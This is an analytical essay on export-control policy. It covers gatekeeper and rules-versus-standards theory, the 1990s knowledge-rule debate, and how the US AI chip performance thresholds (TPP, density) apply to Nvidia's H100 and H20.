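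One remedy is to reward companies for looking. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares strict liability for employees' wrongdoing with schemes that reduce a company's liability if it runs a compliance programme or reports violations. BIS partly does this by considering a company's compliance programme when it sets a penalty. Another is to let the company meet its duty by reporting. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, modelled on money-laundering rules, that would require professionals to report suspicions about clients but not to do anything more to stop them. The EU's duty to notify the authorities works similarly and makes knowledge less dangerous to the seller, though the seller may still lose the sale.

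Raising fines may be less effective than it seems. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Huang considers a government that increases penalties for wrongdoers but detects fewer of them, leaving overall deterrence unchanged. Those whose job is to block wrongdoing then have less reason to make an effort, because the authorities uncover fewer of their failures. Those who only have to report it could have either more reason or less. By this reasoning, a government that wants sellers to screen carefully should fund the search for diverted chips before it increases the punishment for smugglers.

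### Kaplow on rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) helps to explain when a government should leave the judgement to sellers. The paper distinguishes rules from standards by whether officials decide what the law requires before or after people act. A speed limit is a rule because lawmakers choose the number beforehand, while "drive with reasonable care" is a standard because a court decides after an accident what care was required. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work for people to interpret and for courts to apply, so rules become the better choice as the same situation recurs.

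Suppose, again with invented figures, that it costs BIS $5 million to study chips and set a performance threshold, after which a seller can classify an order for $1,000. Under a standard, BIS spends nothing at the start, but each order requires $20,000 of legal work. The threshold is cheaper overall from the 264th order onwards. The theory predicts thresholds for AI chips, which companies sell constantly in similar transactions, and broader tests for unusual goods that are rarely sold. American law broadly follows that pattern. The theory also explains why exporters wanted BIS to name China's advanced chip factories, because otherwise every company has to pay for the same research.

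Kaplow's analysis fits less well when the seller understands the law but lacks the facts. "Do not supply a data centre with a Chinese tenant" would be a rule in Kaplow's sense, since its content is settled in advance, but a manufacturer could understand it and still not know who the tenants are. Making a vague end-use test precise helps with disputes about what "high probability" means, but it doesn't help a seller whose buyer lies.

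Standards should become clearer as courts apply them, but other exporters learn nothing from is-informed letters that BIS does not publish. Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate question from whether its content is fixed in advance. A law fixed in advance can still be complex, as the American chip rules are. In 2024 Wolf called the latest of them "among the most complex and novel export control regulations ever published" and feared that their complexity would make them less effective.

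### Kraakman on gatekeepers

The other theory is gatekeeper liability, which Kraakman (1986) defines in *Gatekeepers* as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. For example, an accountant can refuse to sign false accounts, and a chip seller can refuse to ship to a smuggler.

Zittrain quotes the four conditions under which Kraakman thought such liability appropriate. Among them, the misconduct must be serious and beyond the reach of practicable penalties, as it is for smugglers in countries that will not extradite them. Private incentives to stop it must also be missing or inadequate, as they are when the seller profits from the sale. So the theory predicts that a government will turn to sellers.

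The other two conditions are harder to meet. One is that gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever other suppliers the wrongdoer could turn to. The few companies that design advanced chips have that power over new chips, but a reseller does not, because its customer can buy from another reseller. The other condition is that the law must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. A reseller is better placed to detect it than the chip's designer because the reseller meets the customer. The company best able to refuse a diverter is therefore often badly placed to recognise one, and neither company can detect a use that the buyer has not yet thought of.

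Kraakman, as Zittrain summarises him, also distinguished "bouncers", who turn people away on simple grounds, from "chaperones", who have long relationships with clients and can monitor complicated behaviour. Checking a name against the Entity List is a bouncer's job, but an end-use control on computing requires a chaperone. A manufacturer that sells one batch of servers through a distributor is poorly suited to that role. A cloud company is better suited because it serves the same customer every day. Both kinds of gatekeeper burden innocent people, such as the 98 honest buyers in the screening example, and Kraakman included this concern in his analysis.

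Chips also pass through several gatekeepers. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, criticises earlier work for assuming that each transaction has only one gatekeeper. It points out that lawyers, bankers and accountants all work on the same securities deal and depend on one another. Gatekeeping is harder still in the chip trade, because the manufacturer, distributor and reseller handle the goods in turn, and each may assume that another has checked the final customer.

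Immigration law offers a discouraging precedent for enlisting chip sellers to enforce export controls. In 1986 Kraakman mentioned proposals to penalise employers who hired people without the right to work as an example of third-party liability. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*, a later article on how such laws worked, describes the "chronic failure" of efforts to enlist employers. An employer, like a chip seller, profits from the transaction it is supposed to refuse. The article proposes giving victims, informants and even the targeted wrongdoers an incentive to report employers who do not check. The equivalent in the chip trade would be to reward an employee of the reseller or the smuggler for telling BIS where the servers went.

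## The argument for published lists and the defence of knowledge rules

American exporters were objecting to having to judge their customers' plans long before anyone sold AI chips. In the early 1990s the government began to require such judgments for almost any product, and exporters asked it to publish a list instead. *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) describes the dispute in detail. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, wrote the report while lawmakers were considering a new export control act.

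The rule that exporters disliked came from the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which President George H. W. Bush's administration launched in December 1990, four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Iraq had equipped its weapons programmes partly with ordinary industrial goods from Western companies. The initiative required an exporter to get a licence for almost any item that it "knows" might serve a chemical, biological or missile programme in any way. The exporter also needed a licence if the government told it that an item was going to such a programme. For nuclear weapons, it needed one even if it had only "reason to know". Only Germany and Japan had similar knowledge tests covering every kind of product.

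In December 1993, the Commerce Department issued its "Know Your Customer" guidance and limited the rule to items that would be "directly employed" in a weapons programme. The office said that makers of toilet paper and light bulbs could then stop worrying, but that other companies might still have to make intelligent guesses about which orders to report.

### The objections and the replies

Exporters complained that the rule made them do intelligence work for the government, since they would need costly programmes to find out whether any customer was involved in a forbidden activity. Defenders answered that courts had not generally accepted unreasonable readings of "reason to know", a phrase that had long applied to nuclear exports and appeared in other areas of law. The office supported this answer by citing Senator John Glenn, who wanted strong controls, on his own nuclear proliferation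 bill.

The office also found no sign that the government had penalised any firm for failing to seek a licence for goods it allegedly knew would go to a banned project. Defenders could take this as evidence that honest companies had little to fear. But penalties would also be absent if officials could rarely prove what a seller knew, and then the rule would not have deterred many dishonest companies either. In 1998 a Russian subsidiary of IBM did plead guilty to selling computers to Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory, when it had reason to believe that they would be used in weapons work. It paid an $8.5 million fine. Arzamas-16 was the most famous laboratory of its kind in Russia, so the case is weak evidence of how the law would treat a seller with an obscure customer.

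Another complaint was that honest firms would bear the liability while criminal ones would never apply for a licence. That is true of every licence requirement, because smugglers don't apply for licences to ship listed products either. But a list makes smugglers easier to catch. A customs officer who finds a listed machine without a licence already has most of the evidence, whereas a case about unlisted goods requires proof of what the seller knew.

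Defenders of the rule had in mind a company that is not criminal but finds it easy to ignore what its product will be used for, as long as the product is not on the list. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the example of calutrons, electromagnetic machines that Iraq had built to enrich uranium. Suppose a foreign military research establishment orders unlisted parts that would suit a calutron. The supplier may well realise what they are for. If the law consisted only of a list, the supplier could sell the parts without telling anyone. Under the knowledge rule it has to apply for a licence, and the government learns from the application that a nuclear programme may exist and which method it may be using.

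Many honest exporters had never heard of the rule. Those that obeyed it lost time, and they lost business to those unaware of it. More publicity could reduce this problem, and the 1993 guidance provided some, but a list is still easier to obey than a general duty.

Exporters also objected that the government told only some sellers about a bad customer. Those sellers lost the business, while their competitors unknowingly went on trading with the customer. Commerce officials admitted this and said they would improve. Defenders could reasonably reply that a private warning might save a company from public embarrassment, and that most companies would not want to supply a weapons programme anyway. But neither point makes it fair to warn only one of several competitors, as the government still does through is-informed letters.

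The underlying doubt was whether the rule did any good, since a buyer refused by an American company could often get the same product elsewhere. Supporters of American-only controls compared this argument to justifying the sale of a gun to a criminal because another shop would sell it. The office thought most exporters feared that the licensing process would drive away legitimate customers, and were not trying to keep their rare sales to weapons programmes. It concluded that even a partial control might delay a buyer that was short of money or skill, and that other governments were more likely to adopt a control if the United States went first.

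### The manufacturers' single list

The National Association of Manufacturers wanted to abolish the knowledge test and the practice of informing individual firms. In 1993 it drafted a bill that would have required the government to combine its controls on dual-use goods into one published list. The list would have named every product that needed a licence, and every country and end user for which it needed one. An exporter could then have checked the list to see whether a sale needed a licence, and probably whether the government would grant it.

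The office saw some merit in publishing the names. Many governments had access to less intelligence than the United States, and a public list would tell them and their companies which buyers it considered dangerous. But the office also described several drawbacks. Publishing a name could expose a source or tip off the buyer. If a front company then moved or renamed itself, that might ruin an investigation that was about to break up a whole supply network. Some of the names would be wrong. A company that thought it had been listed unfairly would demand proof, which the government might be unable to give without exposing a source, and the company's own government might take up the complaint.

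Secrecy has limits in any licensing system, because a buyer can often guess that it is under suspicion when the government refuses a licence for its order. The office conceded this, though a buyer in a country with a known weapons programme might think the refusal was because of the country. A refusal also informs only the parties to one sale, whereas publishing a name warns every front company in the network at once.

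These objections apply to listing buyers, not products. A government can publish the precision of a machine tool or the speed of a computer without endangering an informant. The product list had a different weakness, which is that a weapons programme can use parts that nobody thought to list, as in the calutron example.

The bill would also have barred the United States from keeping a product or buyer on the list unless all the significant supplier countries agreed to impose equivalent controls and enforced them as well as it did. This condition had little to do with clarity, and it would have let other countries delay an American control by prolonging the negotiations. The draft allowed emergency exceptions, but only published ones, and it did not seem to let licensing officers act on classified or last-minute information. The existing multilateral groups had agreed on published lists of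 products but not, in advance, on lists of dangerous buyers, so requiring agreement would probably have left many buyers off the list.

### Three compromises

The Office of Technology Assessment also described arrangements that would have kept part of the knowledge rule. The simplest was to require a licence for unlisted goods only when the government had informed the exporter of the danger. Companies would not have had to judge their customers, and officials could still have stopped sales they knew about. But the supplier of calutron parts would no longer have had to report its suspicions, so the government could have acted only on what it had already discovered. Germany, which had a broader knowledge rule, was apparently willing to accept this version for the European Union.

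Another possibility was to keep the knowledge duty but apply it only to a second published list, of products that did not normally need a licence but could significantly help a weapons programme. A company that made none of these products could ignore the rule, and a company that made any of them could ask the government for an opinion on a prospective buyer. The government could publish the opinion so that other sellers would know too. Publishing opinions would have been fairer than warning one seller at a time, but it would have carried some of the same risks as publishing a list of names. The rule would have covered the calutron parts only if somebody had thought to put them on the second list.

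The third compromise was to make exporters report certain sales rather than apply for a licence. The reporting list could have included products that were not critical to a weapon, as long as buying them might indicate that a country was building one. Analysts could then have looked for suspicious combinations of purchases. An order of magnets, for example, might suggest a calutron if the buyer also ordered vacuum pumps and large power supplies. The list would have been longer than the control lists, and more companies would have had to file reports, but they would not have had to wait for permission. The disadvantage was that the goods would still have been shipped. Exporters also had reason to fear that competitors might learn who their customers were.

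Of the three, only reporting did not depend on the seller's suspicions or on the government having already discovered the buyer. It would have worked best if many countries had taken part, since buyers could otherwise have avoided it by buying elsewhere, but the office thought that even an American list would have helped considerably.

Congress did not settle the matter. The existing export control act lapsed in August 1994, and lawmakers did not pass a lasting replacement until 2018. The Congressional Research Service (2009) still described two camps, one that mainly wanted to promote exports and another that was wary of loosening controls further. The European Union's first dual-use regulation, adopted in December 1994, went beyond Germany's compromise by including the exporter's duty to notify the authorities. Reporting without licensing has since reappeared in the United States, in the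 November 2026 rule's exclusion for American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster.

### The same arguments about chips

The manufacturers eventually got a published list of buyers in February 1997, when the Commerce Department began publishing the Entity List. By October 2025 it had more than 3,000 names, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025). A separate list of military end users had about 400 more. But the department also kept the knowledge rule.

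The association was commenting on the rule, since suspended, that extends these listings to any company at least half owned by listed ones. It repeated several complaints from the early 1990s. It argued that the rule would hand "an important government function" to industry, and that the government was much better placed to identify military end users and should go on naming them. It added that the necessary research might count as espionage in some countries. It also said that commercial screening services used different data, so two exporters could check the same buyer and get different answers. It asked BIS to help align the services' lists so that every company could work from the same list.

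The association also wanted clearer wording. BIS had warned exporters that "significant minority ownership" by a listed company was a red flag, but had not said how much ownership counted as significant. The association proposed borrowing tests from American reviews of foreign investment, such as whether the listed company had a seat on the board.

The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in 1994 that a listed company can carry on under another name, and the suspended rule is partly a response to that weakness. The Semiconductor Industry Association preferred a narrower remedy, in which BIS would mark only the listed companies that had diverted goods to their affiliates or posed a significant risk of doing so. This would spare thousands of harmless subsidiaries, but BIS would have to find the evidence first, and a newly created affiliate has no history to examine. The association also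 observed that an affiliate could escape the ownership test by changing its shareholders. BIS's guidance already barred exporters from taking part in an unauthorised sale if they knew that the buyer was a front for a listed company, whoever owned the shares. Even a rule based on percentage ownership therefore needed a knowledge rule to cover such cases.

Sales of advanced chips to China have tested both approaches. According to CSIS, the United States for years blocked direct sales to customers openly tied to the Chinese military but allowed sales of the same chips to commercial buyers. This stopped the direct sales but did little to prevent purchases through shell companies, much as critics of published names had predicted. The knowledge-based controls on military uses in China, some of which were in force for much of that period, did not stop those purchases either. In October 2022 the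 government adopted a broader objective control, requiring a licence to send the chips to anyone in China.

Chip companies have continued to ask for numerical thresholds. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 for chip factories and packaging companies, presumes that many advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the company can show otherwise. Two months later the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked BIS to exempt all chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, a third of the 30 billion that it took to be the government's main concern. It also pointed out that a packaging company could not accurately vouch for a finished chip before receiving the parts to package.

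Supporters of stricter controls wanted clarity about the same rule for the opposite reason. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to make clear that the rule was still in effect, in a letter described in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026). He thought loopholes were undermining the restrictions on AI chips. In November 2026 BIS kept the presumption and reduced the number of ways to overcome it.

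A published rule gives companies little certainty if the government may not enforce it. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for 18 months after BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) quotes Felice Laird, a consultant and former Commerce official, who called the situation "really scary" and advised companies to "comply with the rules as they are published".

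The government's case for end-use controls has changed since 1994, when defenders worried about unlisted parts. AI chips are on the list, but the list governs shipments, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting the chips in another country. BIS (2026) gave this as the reason for its November rule on remote access.

### Ordinary goods and allied governments

One of Wolf's arguments for end-use and end-user controls concerns human rights. Governments that spy on or persecute their own people mostly use widely available products. A police force can build a surveillance system from ordinary cameras, servers and hard drives, and the DNA sequencer it uses to identify members of a minority may be the same model a hospital uses to diagnose disease. If governments put such products on a control list, they would have to license a great deal of harmless trade. Wolf therefore thinks they also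 need controls based on the buyer and the use, and controls on services.

The manufacturers' single list, which was to include end users, would have covered part of this. In October 2019, for example, BIS put police bureaus in Xinjiang and the camera maker Hikvision on the Entity List. A seller can look up those names without guessing what a buyer plans to do. A knowledge rule is needed for buyers that the government hasn't named, such as a new distributor that supplies the same police.

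But if only one country imposes such controls, the buyer can get its cameras from another. Wolf testified in May 2024 that no other country had matched the American end-use controls on chipmaking, the Entity List or the controls on services to Chinese chip factories. He expected these measures to lose their effect quickly. He was more hopeful about the controls on specific chipmaking machines, which Japan and the Netherlands had joined. He gave no measurements, but his impressions support what exporters had argued in the 1990s about goods available elsewhere.

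Wolf suggested that the difference arose partly because most of the foreign officials, businesspeople and academics he met at conferences believed governments should control a product only if something in the product itself connected it to weapons. A list of specialised machines is easier to reconcile with that belief than a rule against helping a commercial chip factory.

Allied governments also have fewer legal powers. CSIS compared them in March 2025.

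| | Can it control products outside the multilateral lists? | Can it restrict named buyers? | Which uses can trigger a licence requirement for unlisted goods? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, on broad security and foreign policy grounds | Weapons of mass destruction, military uses, and advanced chipmaking in China |
| European Union | Only through its member states | Only through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses, and cyber-surveillance |
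| Germany and the Netherlands | Yes | Only through EU sanctions | The same as the EU |
| Japan | Yes | Yes, mainly over weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| South Korea and Taiwan | Yes | Yes, but more narrowly than the United States | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |

The table helps explain why Washington has found it easier to get allies to list machines than to get them to adopt its end-use controls. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its list in 2023 under a 1949 law. The Dutch relied on an article of the EU regulation that lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. But a European government could restrict a named Chinese company only if all EU members agreed on sanctions.

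The EU's power over cyber-surveillance exports comes closest to what Wolf wants, because it lets governments control unlisted products that might be used for repression. CSIS describes it as untested. But the regulation defines these products as only those specially designed for covert surveillance, so an ordinary street camera would usually fall outside it.

Allied lists have also had problems. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites, Japanese firms moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal because Japan's controls did not cover its technology abroad. In March 2023 Japan and the Netherlands announced plans to control chipmaking equipment, but the controls took effect in July and September, which gave buyers time to prepare. China imported $5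 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July of that year, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from those two countries.

China now has powers much like the American ones. Its export control law of 2020 lets it require licences for unlisted goods that might endanger its "national security or national interests", and regulations issued in 2024 provide for a list of restricted foreign buyers. The Semiconductor Industry Association fears that foreign governments will copy American controls and use them against American companies.

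CSIS concludes that allies have done less than the United States partly because they lack legal authority, but that their willingness to act and capacity to enforce also matter. Taiwan, for example, already had the power to restrict named buyers but did not add Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list until June 2025.

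## Technical thresholds and products designed to fall below them

Governments find it easier to agree on lists of machines than on lists of buyers, partly because a list of machines can refer to a measurement that every country makes in the same way. Machine tools, for example, cut and shape metal into parts for cars and medical implants, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment they can also make precision missile parts and the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Nobody can tell from the machine itself which of these it will make, so the lists cover machines precise enough for the most demanding work.

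### A limit tied to a published test

The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation amending Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2019) sets out the EU's list, which covers a computer-controlled lathe if at least two of its axes can move in coordination and its "unidirectional positioning repeatability" is 0.9 micrometres or less on an axis shorter than a metre. The limit is 1.1 micrometres for longer axes. For the largest five-axis milling machines it is 6 micrometres, less than a tenth of the width of a typical human hair.

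Repeatability measures how closely a machine returns to the same point when it approaches from the same direction. The control list refers to ISO 230-2:2014, a test published by the International Organization for Standardization. An engineer moves the axis to a series of positions, five times from each direction, and measures where it stops. For each direction, the repeatability at a position is four times the standard deviation of the stopping points. The largest value among the positions is the figure for that direction, and the control list uses the smaller of the two directions' figures. A standard deviation of 0.2 micrometres in this calculation gives a repeatability of 0.8 micrometres, which puts the lathe on the list, while 0.25 gives 1.0, which leaves it outside this entry.

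The builder can test five machines of the same model and use their average as the model's stated value, rather than testing every machine. It then knows whether the model is on the list before it has found a customer. An inspector can repeat the test on a machine in a warehouse without knowing anything about the buyer. If a foreign government adopts the same entry, as Britain has, 0.9 micrometres means the same thing in both countries. Because the entry names the 2014 edition of the standard, a later revision does not automatically change the law.

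The list also requires builders to ignore measurement uncertainty, so a builder whose machine scores 0.89 micrometres cannot argue that the true value might be 0.95. But it does not specify which five machines to test, and some machines can be more accurate than the limit even when the average is not. As a partial safeguard, the builder of an unlisted model within 0.7 micrometres of the limit should have to reaffirm its accuracy every 18 months. For the short-axis lathe, that covers models with a repeatability of up to 1.6 micrometres.

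A precise technical threshold only determines which sales officials will review, and they may approve most of them. In 1992 the US Commerce Department approved 575 licences for machine tools, worth about $456 million, and refused 12, according to the Office of Technology Assessment.

### The formulas for AI chips

The American entry for AI chips, ECCN 3A090, works in a similar way but uses calculated performance. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the two formulas, for total processing performance (TPP) and for performance density:

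*TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length*

*performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area*

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, that the chip could perform in theory. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a chip does when it runs an AI model. Manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Many chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length cancels that difference. If the results for different bit lengths still differ, the highest one counts. A TPP of 4,800, for example, corresponds to 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

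The applicable die area is the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing), counting only those made with a modern process that uses three-dimensional transistors.

Nvidia's published specifications for two of its chips are enough for the calculation. The H100, released in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 296 trillion. Each chip has a die of about 814 square millimetres.

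| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 |
| Performance density | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 |

Nvidia also advertises the H100 at twice this speed for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the zeros in the data, but BIS counts only the ordinary "dense" speed.

The limits below are from entry 3A090 as it stood in August 2026 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The entry covers a data-centre chip if it meets both conditions in any row.

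| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | Why the H20 escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | TPP is about half the limit |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Density is about half the limit |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | TPP is 32 too low |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Density is 0.3 too low |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold in the first row. The H20 falls 1.3 per cent below the threshold in the third row and 9 per cent below the one in the fourth.

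The density limits also affected how Nvidia could build the H20. A chip with the same TPP on a die of less than 740 square millimetres would have been cheaper, but its density would have been above 3.2 and it would have needed a licence. BIS counts the whole area of the die, including parts that do nothing, so Nvidia could use the H100's large die with many of its computing units switched off.

Chip figures are easier to check than machine-tool figures because they don't require laser measurements. BIS requires the theoretical maximum speed and assumes that it is the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its manuals or brochures, so a company cannot give BIS a lower figure than it advertises to customers. These documents do not prove which chips are in a shipment, however. The January 2026 policy on selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires an independent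 laboratory to review every shipment before it leaves the United States.

### From the A100 to the H20

The first version of 3A090 was easier to avoid. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) introduced it, together with an end-use control on certain items for supercomputers in China. A chip came under 3A090 only if it had a processing performance of at least 4,800, calculated much like TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition made technical sense because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share their results. Nvidia's A100 only just met both conditions, with a processing performance of 4,992 and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second.

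Because the controls covered only chips that met both thresholds, Nvidia could avoid them by reducing connection speed, the less valuable feature. The A800, which it made for China, had the A100's full computing speed but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 likewise had the H100's computing speed, more than three times the threshold, but slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. CSIS points out that manufacturers could also have understated the connection speed, or sold chips whose connection speed the buyer could adjust afterwards.

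In October 2023, BIS (2023) rewrote the entry. It removed the connection test, kept 4,800 as a limit sufficient by itself, and added the combinations of TPP and density. The A800 and H800 now needed licences. BIS had consulted its technical advisory committees about the new limits. It also wanted to simplify the calculations. One company had complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule, and BIS changed the text although it disagreed.

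By November 2023 Nvidia was preparing the H20. In early December the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, criticised companies that redesigned chips around a "cut line" so that China could still use them for AI. In remarks quoted by CSIS, she said of such a chip, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia began selling the H20 in 2024 and did not need a licence to sell it to China until April 2025, 16 months after her speech.

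### The letter of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia in an is-informed letter that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the published limits had not changed and the chip was still below them. Nvidia told its investors that the government's reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. It also said the change could cost it up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments.

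The EAR define a supercomputer by the combined speed of a system within a certain volume. One of the qualifying speeds is 200 petaflops (200 million billion calculations per second) on 32-bit numbers. An H20 reaches about 44 teraflops at that precision, so roughly 4,500 of them in one hall would qualify. A limit on each chip cannot prevent this, because a buyer can make up for weak chips by buying more. BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres deals with quantity differently, through a limit on the combined TPP available to Chinese customers, according to Morrison Foerster.

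Nvidia said the letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed of its connections or a combination of the two. The government had acted because it feared a particular end use, but in practice it set a new technical limit for one company. AMD, a competitor, disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308 chip. In August the government began licensing some H20 sales, so officials were reviewing a chip that the published list still did not control.

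The episode makes a published threshold less useful to sellers. Nvidia could determine that the H20 needed no licence under 3A090, but not how long that would remain true.

### Is designing to the limit a failure of the control?

A government that publishes a limit tells sellers exactly what they may still sell, and they will probably build it. This doesn't necessarily mean the control has failed, because if the government chose the limit well, it has decided to allow chips just below it. An H20 has 15 per cent of the TPP of an H100, so a Chinese buyer needs almost seven H20s, with the extra servers and electricity, to get the same theoretical computing speed. Buyers of the H800, however, gave up no computing speed, because the 2022 test let the manufacturer choose which of two features to reduce. The 2023 test required the manufacturer to reduce the feature that BIS considered most important.

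BIS can also revise a limit when manufacturers find a way around it, but this causes problems with or without advance notice. In 2023 companies asked for more notice of changes. BIS replied that delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire important chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. A sudden change prevents this but can leave a company with billions of dollars of inventory it cannot sell.

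A lower limit is not always safer. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) argued that controls on weaker products give foreign competitors a much larger protected market, and so more reason to invest, than controls on the most advanced products, which leave them only a small market that is expensive to pursue. As evidence that controls in general can strengthen foreign competitors, it cited a market analysis in which Chinese manufacturers won 47 per cent of Chinese chip factories' equipment tenders from January to August 2023. The figure shows that Chinese suppliers were already strong, but not how much of their business resulted from the controls.

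### What TPP leaves out

The H20 was better than the H100 at reading data from memory, which it can do at about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. This speed matters when a language model writes an answer, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each new token (a word or part of a word).

Suppose a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes and it is answering a single user. An H100 needs at least 21 milliseconds to read all the weights for each token, which limits it to about 48 tokens per second. An H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds and can reach about 57. A chip serving many users at once can read each weight once and use it for several of them. Computing speed then becomes the bottleneck and the H100 is faster, as it also is in most training. TPP therefore ranks the two chips correctly for only some kinds of work.

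CSIS considers memory bandwidth the main gap in the controls of 2022 and 2023. In December 2024 BIS added a limit for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit next to an AI processor. The limit was 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which BIS believed covered all high-bandwidth memory then in production, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. But it does not apply to memory that a manufacturer has already packaged with a chip whose main function is processing. For the next four months, a supplier needed a licence to sell the memory alone to a Chinese company, but Nvidia could sell that company an H20 with the same kind of memory attached without a licence.

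Export controls in the 1990s had the same difficulty. The United States measured computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, noted that MTOPS showed a computer's raw speed but not its performance in a particular application.

A government can respond by measuring more things. For example, BIS used to identify advanced memory chips by the size of their smallest features, 18 nanometres or less. As manufacturers found other ways to pack in more memory, BIS replaced this test with limits on the area of each memory cell and on the amount of memory per square millimetre. According to Cleary Gottlieb, BIS later tightened both limits and added a third, on the number of vertical connections through the chip. Each new measure closes a gap, but it also gives sellers another calculation and designers another limit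 to design under.

With an end-use control, the government doesn't have to choose the right technical measure. A rule covering chips "for running large AI models" would apply to the H20 whatever its TPP, but the seller would have to find out what each buyer planned to run. A rough technical measure can still be better if it separates most dangerous products from most harmless ones.

### Limits that age

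Until 1993 an American company needed a licence to export a computer faster than 12.5 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to most destinations. By then the rule covered ordinary desktop computers. The Office of Technology Assessment listed a PC with Intel's new Pentium processor at 67 MTOPS, more than five times the limit, and an Apple computer at about 107. A 1992 Commerce Department study had found machines above the limit available from Brazil, India, China and four other places outside COCOM, the Western group that coordinated export controls during the Cold War.

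In September 1993 the Clinton administration announced that it would raise the limit to 194 MTOPS, the most COCOM's rules allowed. The Commerce Department estimated that this would free about $30 billion of computer exports a year from licensing, roughly half the computer trade that then needed some kind of licence. The administration also proposed raising COCOM's own limit to 500, but the other members accepted only 260. In March 1994 the administration stopped requiring individual licences for computers of up to 1,000 MTOPS going to the countries COCOM had targeted, but it kept a limit of 500 for countries it suspected of seeking nuclear weapons.

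Raising a limit keeps ordinary products out of the licensing system, but it does not show that the new limit is in the right place. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that American weapons designers had used the Cray X-MP, an early-1980s supercomputer that ran at roughly 235 MTOPS. The limit of March 1994 was about four times as high. But no number of MTOPS marked the point at which a country could build a bomb. The United States had developed advanced nuclear weapons with much slower machines than the Cray, and the Soviet Union and China with slower ones still. Faster computers helped designers refine a weapon and reduce the number of explosive tests, from 180 for a weapon of 1955 to fewer than five for one of the 1980s.

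Buyers could also connect several computers to exceed the performance of any one of them. The hardware and software for this were widely available, though some weapons simulations needed a single processor with a large memory.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the government had kept raising the limits because it thought older computers were too widespread to control. The government had not explained which security interests each limit protected, and GAO could not assess the reasons for the July 1999 limit. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already described fixed thresholds for supercomputers as obsolete and called for a better way to index performance levels.

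An index would raise the limit automatically as computers improved. Whether that is wise depends on the purpose of the control. If the purpose is to keep a country from getting a weapon that requires a certain amount of computing, an index would eventually allow the sale of computers powerful enough for it. The AI chip controls are meant more to keep the United States ahead of its rivals. According to CSIS, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in 2022 that the country should keep "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. A rising limit could preserve such a lead while letting companies sell older products.

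BIS has nevertheless kept 4,800 as its main performance figure since 2022, and consumer products have passed it. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released that year, has a TPP of about 5,285.

### "Designed or marketed for use in datacenters"

BIS considers what a chip's manufacturer intended it for, to avoid restricting gaming cards as earlier controls restricted Pentium PCs. A chip that is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" is outside 3A090 if its TPP is below 4,800. If its TPP is 4,800 or more, 3A090 covers the chip, but a licence exception may allow the sale.

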